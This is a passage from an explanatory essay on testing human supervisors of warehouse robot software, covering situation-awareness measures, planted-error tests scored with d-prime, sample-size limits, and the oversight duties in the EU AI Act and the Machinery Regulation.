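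Of the 152 studies, 64 followed the SAGAT method properly and had enough participants. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 94 percent of those 64. Shortening the procedure risks making the measure less reliable.

Endsley was comparing her own method, SAGAT, with a rival, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity comes from her reviews. This is less serious than it sounds, because the reviews cover more than 200 studies, mostly by other people. A harder problem is that researchers are less likely to publish a study that fails to find the expected difference, which would make both methods look better than they are. SAGAT is still the better choice for a simulator on present evidence, but it can't be used on a live shift.

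### Whether awareness is more than a label

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness exists to be measured. Suppose an investigator writes that the worker missed the boxes because she had lost situation awareness, but the only evidence of the loss is that she missed them. The investigator has then renamed the event without explaining it.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made this objection in *Human factors and folk models*, with complacency as their main example. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommended focusing less on inferred states of mind and more on what people do.

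Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness along with mental workload and trust in automation. They cited many experiments that measured these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence could disprove claims about them.

The reply is convincing for awareness. A tester using SAGAT can score a worker's answers without knowing whether the worker will later catch the fault, so the reasoning isn't circular. Predictions about awareness also sometimes fail. Students in Kaber and Endsley's study understood their tasks better when the computer made or helped make the choices, which is not what the simplest account of the out-of-the-loop problem predicts.

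The objection applies more strongly to complacency. Missed failures alone do not show that people checked too rarely. A researcher has to count how often people check before anything goes wrong, as Bahner and colleagues did. The researcher also has to specify how many checks the risk warranted, which few workplaces could do.

The objection still applies after an accident, because nobody had stopped the warehouse to ask the worker questions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites Dekker's later warning that investigators use "losing SA" as an accusation. A recording of the worker's screen and alarms is better evidence than that label.

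*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, argues that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. For example, a picker might see the boxes and press the button, but if the alert arrives underneath forty others, the warehouse has information that the worker at the desk lacks. However "awareness" is defined, some tests should start with the picker's button instead of at the desk.

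### How well awareness predicts performance

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, say the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique. They also cite Endsley's meta-analysis, in which 89 percent of the studies using objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46.

That average may be too high. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected that selecting results by statistical significance exaggerates them. In a study of 20 people, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant, so an average of only the significant positive results from such studies would exceed 0.44 even if the true correlation were 0.2. Endsley and Sasangohar reply that the critics' own analysis, which found weak links,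 ignored which aspects of awareness should affect which aspects of performance. That is a fair criticism of the analysis, but it does not answer the objection about significance. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance.

Awareness measured this way is useful for comparing two screens or two ways of dividing the work, but it is a poor substitute for watching whether people catch faults. Even at a correlation of 0.46, awareness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance (0.46² = 0.21). In the Idaho experiment, participants scored close to the maximum on awareness questions under every arrangement, yet handled faults much better under some than others. To find out how many blocked aisles the worker would catch, an employer has to show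 her some and count how many she notices.

### Planting errors

A planted error is a known fault that a tester deliberately puts into a machine's output or a simulation. Software testers have long done the same with programs. The advantage over waiting for real errors is that the tester knows how many there were. Gan and Gan propose a procedure that would look like this in the warehouse:

1. Choose one class of failure from the failure table, such as a blocked aisle. The result will not show how well the worker handles a lost radio link.
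2. Collect cases she has not seen before, and have somebody else establish the truth about each one, for example by walking down the aisle.
3. Mix in clean cases, in which the aisle really is clear.
4. Count false alarms as well as misses. A worker who reports every aisle as blocked would otherwise get a perfect score.
5. Test her both with the software's aisle markings and without them, using different cases each time.

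The tester should also time each decision, because a correct decision that takes 40 seconds is too late if the employer has allowed only 20 for a takeover.

In the test with the markings, the tester should separately report how many blocked aisles the worker catches among those the software marked as clear. Suppose the software flags 80 of 100 blocked aisles and marks the other 20 as clear. A worker who simply copies the markings catches 80, which looks good, but she misses all 20 aisles where the software was wrong and the warehouse needed her to notice.

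Most of this testing can take place in a simulator, with recorded pictures. On a live shift, a tester could lock the robots out of an aisle, using something other than the software under test, and then leave empty boxes there. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it showed its testers dangerous commands that could not run.

### Putting misses and false alarms in one number

It is hard to compare a worker who catches half the faults and rarely raises a false alarm with one who catches more but raises many. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

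d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases she reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases she reports. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Five percent lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so z(5%) is −1.645.

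The formula assumes that every aisle gives the worker a weaker or stronger impression of being blocked. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for clear aisles and another, centered higher, for blocked aisles. She reports an aisle as blocked when the impression passes some threshold. The index is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, so it measures how well she can tell blocked aisles from clear ones, wherever she sets her threshold.

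In an example from Gan and Gan, people catch 50 percent of errors without their automatic checker, with false alarms on 5 percent of clean cases. Their d' is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With the checker, they catch 91.1 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Since z(91.1%) is about 1.348, their d' rises to 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993. The table adds two other cases for comparison:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
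|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| Without the checker, but quicker to report | 78.9% | 20% | 1.645 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The people in the second row catch many more errors than those in the first, but only because they have a lower threshold for flagging a case. They are no better at telling good cases from bad. Flipping a coin catches as many errors as the people in the first row do, even though the result is unrelated to whether a case is good or bad.

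The index can also show how much the machine adds. If the person and the machine draw on independent evidence, the square of their combined score equals the sum of the squares of their separate scores. In the example, the checker contributes 2.993² − 1.645² = 6.25, as expected from a checker that scores 2.5 by itself. If the people had reached only 2.6 with the same checker, it would have added about 4. The rest would have been lost either because they and the checker relied on the same evidence or because they deferred to it when they knew better. Some of the loss could also come from a checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" without a confidence level.

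Scoring the machine by itself can also help the tester notice when the software has stopped recognising something, such as boxes in a new kind of wrapping, while it still appears to be running normally. To do this, the tester repeats the scoring every few months with new cases from current work and checks whether the score has fallen.

### How many cases are enough

Small tests give only rough estimates. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan estimate a standard error of about 0.25 for d' in their example, so the true value could easily be between 1.15 and 2.14. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, that range corresponds to catching between 31 and 69 percent of faults.

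Adding 300 clean cases reduces the standard error to 0.16 and narrows the range to between 38 and 62 percent. Clean cases help so much because false alarms are rare, and five in a hundred is a small number to base an estimate on. Clean cases are also easy to collect, since ordinary work supplies plenty of them.

A test of 200 cases can show that a worker who needs to catch 90 percent is catching only half, but it is too small to detect a drop from 50 to 45 percent between tests. Averaging six workers' results would lower the standard error of d' to about 0.10, but the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the drop would change d' by only about 0.13. An employer who wants to work out its skill reserve from how fast skill fades will need long gaps between tests or many more cases.

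A perfect score also leaves some doubt about a worker's miss rate. A worker who misses 5 percent of faults still has a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 out of 60. Catching all 60 planted faults therefore rules out only miss rates above about 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 percent takes about 300 planted faults with none missed. At one planted fault per shift and five shifts a week, 60 faults take twelve weeks and 300 take more than a year, by which time the supplier will probably have changed the software.

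### When the test misleads

People look harder for a fault when they expect one. A worker has more reason to study each picture in a session where half the aisles are blocked than on a shift where one in a thousand is. The nuclear crews who faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios were probably looking for it by the second. A simulator session therefore measures what a worker can do when she is trying. Measuring her usual performance requires rare faults spread over ordinary shifts.

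The employer can announce that planted faults will appear without saying when. If it keeps them secret, workers will find out, and some will feel tricked. The announcement may well make people more watchful, which is welcome, but the results then apply only while the employer keeps planting faults.

Announced tests can also slow a worker's response, because she may assume that a real fault is a test. She should treat every fault as real, and the tester should reveal a planted one only after she has acted.

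Another problem is that testers can plant only the faults they think of. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues that the way people actually work always differs from the way others imagine it. It describes a study of anaesthetic teams who could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on their new monitoring display unless they rearranged it. They did so before every operation and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Testing those teams on the display as delivered would not have shown how they actually worked.

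The tester should therefore use the worker's own screen layout and let calls from the packing stations continue during the test. The planted boxes should look like the ones that actually fall, half hidden behind the racking in poor light. Pickers and near-miss records are better sources of such cases than the tester's imagination. Some cases should also be unfamiliar, because software often fails when the work changes, and those changes are new to the worker too.

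### When testing turns into surveillance

Some researchers have looked for ways to measure awareness continuously instead of testing it occasionally. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied brain sensors as a way to follow people's awareness without stopping their work. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues tried to estimate awareness from what people do as they work.

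Neither bodily signals nor self-reported awareness is a sound basis for judging an employee. Bodily signals also change with stress and workload, so a sensor could mistake a worried worker for an inattentive one. Kintz and colleagues estimated the awareness people reported, which may be closer to confidence, as the research on SART suggests. An employer that rated staff with such a system could end up rewarding the most self-assured.

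Planted faults measure something more relevant, but managers can also misuse them. Suppose two workers each take a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, and both raise false alarms on 5 percent of the clean ones. One catches 50 percent of the faults and the other catches 60 percent. Their d' scores differ by 0.25, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.35, so their order could easily reverse if they took the test again. A manager who sets pay by these scores is partly paying for luck. Workers would also have good reason to warn each other about planted faults, and if they did, the test would no longer measure how well they catch faults on their own.

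Results for the whole desk are more reliable than individual results and usually more useful. If five of six workers miss the same blocked aisle, the camera is probably in the wrong place. Before the first test, the employer and the workers should agree on who will see individual results and how long the employer will keep them, and the employer should rule out using them for pay or discipline. Each worker should see her own results the same day, with the camera picture of what she missed, because she has almost no other way to find out.

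## What the law requires of manufacturers and employers

The European Union has the most explicit rules on how people should supervise machines. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the companies that supply AI systems and on the employers that use them, but does not tell employers how to test whether their supervision works. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or deciding asylum cases, or because the safety of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, depends on it.

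### What the supplier must make possible

Under Article 14, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition of the text, lists five things that the overseers must be able to do. At the warehouse desk, they might look like this:

| The overseer must be able to | At the control desk |
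|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that shiny film confuses the scanners, and can compare the map with the cameras |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | She has seen the software mark a blocked aisle as clear |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that "clear" may refer to a scan made 25 minutes ago |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | She can close an aisle that the software wants to use |
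| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop the fleet without blocking a fire exit |

The supplier can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or both. The supplier must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves open how much is enough.

The second ability concerns automation bias, which Article 14 names explicitly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat the duty as just telling people that the bias exists. Training and instructions have not prevented automation bias in experiments, so a paragraph in a manual is unlikely to. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias, because Article 14 calls for effective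 oversight. This reading fits the wording, but courts have not tested it because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

They also point out that a supplier could protect itself by making users too suspicious, for instance by having the system warn that its results may be wrong. The employer would then pay for the needless interventions. A fleet system that prompted the worker to double-check every aisle might look compliant but leave her no time to check any aisle properly.

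### What the employer must do

The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, while the employer sets the workload, staffing and bonuses. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious enough risk, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

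Authority is the easiest of these to check. A worker who has to phone a manager before stopping the fleet probably lacks it. Support is vaguer, and could reasonably include enough time to look at the cameras and a colleague to send into the aisle, but Article 26 does not mention workload, competing duties or how many machines one person may oversee. It also doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think employers should have to address it where they control its causes, because the two articles belong together.

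Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Article 26 does not require the employer to consult them, but the EU's general workplace safety directive of 1989 already requires this when employers plan new technology.

### The postponed timetable

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started. The legislators postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules were behind schedule.

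| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems will remain exempt after these dates. A supplier that sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption also covers the organisations that use the system. A company could therefore buy hiring software in 2030 that first went on sale in November 2027, and neither the supplier nor the company would have the duties in Articles 14 and 26. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

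An employer who wants a system designed for oversight should therefore write the five abilities into the purchase contract instead of assuming the law guarantees them.

### Why machinery now has separate rules

The same amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, so Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to high-risk AI in factory and warehouse robots, even after August 2028. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators wanted to avoid overlap between the two laws and simplify the rules for companies that build AI into machines.

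Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to this in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a warehouse forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the failure. They argue that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules until 2028, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but these cannot create protections that are missing from the law.

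The complaint about a gap until 2028 is only partly fair. The AI Act's rules for products had not started to apply, and the amendment postponed them to August 2028 for other products too, so machinery would have had to wait just as long under the AI Act. The worry about what the new rules will contain is stronger. The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over, including the section that contains Article 14 and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The list does not include Article 26, which requires employers to assign competent people with authority. That requirement may have no counterpart in the Machinery Regulation, because the regulation is about how manufacturers design and build machines.

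The workplace safety directive of 1989 partly fills this gap. It requires employers to give workers safety training when they introduce new equipment, and to repeat it periodically if necessary. But it contains nothing as specific as Article 26 about the authority of a person who supervises a machine.

Whether the AI requirements will apply to the fleet software depends on what the software does. Under the amended definition, AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger people is. A camera system that recognises pickers and triggers a robot's brakes clearly counts. The route software is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that it only saves time, since the brakes protect people if it chooses a bad route. A pickers' union could reply that a wrong route sends robots towards people they would not otherwise come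 near. The employer should ask the supplier which parts it has classified as safety components, and why.

### What the supervisor of a mobile robot must see and do

The Machinery Regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, whether or not it uses AI. They apply from 20 January 2027, more than a year and a half before the deadline for the AI requirements. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies.

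Section 3.2.4 of the regulation's Annex III requires such machinery to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This is a device through which a person receives information and alerts from the machine and can give it limited orders from a distance. The manufacturer must provide the following:

- The supervisor gets a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
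- The machine alerts her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need her intervention.
- She can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but the function must not allow any other action.
- She can do these things only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.
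- The machine cannot operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

Under the last rule, the warehouse robots must not keep operating if the supervisory function fails. Nobody has to watch them all the time, because the regulation defines the function as "non permanent surveillance". The robots must also perform their safety functions by themselves, even when a supervisor is giving orders, so the law does not rely on a person at a desk to stop a robot in time. Depending on the risk, they must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or both.

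Section 3.2.4 does not include rerouting a robot or closing an aisle among the actions permitted to the desk worker through the supervisory function, so the manufacturer may have to provide these separately through the fleet software. When she steers a stuck robot with a joystick, she becomes its "driver" under the regulation, and stricter rules apply. The robot must then stop automatically if she loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if it receives no validating signal within a set time.

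The requirement that she can see the area makes sense for starting or moving a robot, but it is a poor rule for stopping one. Read literally, it would disable her stop control in an aisle without a camera or when the robot's obstacle sensor has failed, which is when she might need it most. A manufacturer can avoid the camera problem by making camera coverage a condition of use, but the Commission needs to clarify the wording.

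The requirement for a "complete and accurate" view is also hard to meet. When the software wrongly marks aisle 6 as clear, the worker can get that view only from independent evidence, such as a camera picture. But the manufacturer may not know where the employer will later put racking that blocks a camera. Its instructions must describe the intended travel areas and danger zones, so the employer can at least compare these with the site each time the layout changes.

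### Whether people can do what the rules demand

All these rules depend on a suitable person being able to catch at least some of a machine's failures. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are largely unable to perform the oversight such policies require. As a result, Green argued, the policies create a false sense of security about flawed systems and let suppliers and agencies avoid accountability for the harm those systems cause. In a workplace, the blame can fall on the supervising worker instead.

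Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The experiments in which most people followed a wrong diagnosis or approved a dangerous command support Green's first point. But some robots stop and signal for help, so oversight doesn't always require people to catch errors that the system gives no sign of. Green also studied policies on government algorithms, where a person often reviews a recommendation about somebody else's case, so the conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to robots with their own brakes.

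Under the AI Act, human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a supplier has met the other requirements, so a supplier cannot use oversight as an excuse for an inaccurate system. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a supplier or employer whose overseers habitually defer to the machine could be breaking the law, which would answer Green's complaint about accountability.

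That second reply depends on enforcement, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be difficult. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes. The right answer may also be disputed. In an example they discuss, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the supplier's fairness threshold of 80 percent, but the difference is only one person, so an overseer might reasonably accept the result.

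Supervision of physical machines should be easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a box is in the aisle. An employer that regularly plants errors to see whether workers catch them would also have more than the single result an accident provides. Green wants similar evidence, but would require it before the system goes into use.

### Keeping competence after the first day

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how an overseer is to stay competent or requires practice hours or periodic tests like those for pilots and reactor operators. The European Parliament had warned, in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, that reliance on AI makes people "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills".

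The requirement of "necessary competence" is better read as a duty that continues for as long as a person does the job, because someone who has lost a skill no longer has that competence. An employer could still argue that a training certificate from 2028 is enough in 2032. Suppliers could make the continuing duty explicit by putting regular practice in the instructions, which employers have to follow. The AI Act's general duty on AI literacy adds little. As amended in July 2026, it requires suppliers and employers to support their staff's learning, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

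Workplace safety law in the United States is less specific about supervision. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. This general duty covers hazards from a warehouse robot whether or not it uses AI, but it does not specify what a supervisor should see or be able to do. An inspector also has to show that the hazard was recognised.

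The US rules for forklifts are more concrete about competence. They require employers to evaluate each driver at least once every three years, and to retrain a driver after an accident, a near miss or unsafe driving. A European or American warehouse could apply the same schedule to the person who supervises the sixty robots that replaced the forklifts, though three years is a long time to leave seldom-used skills unchecked.
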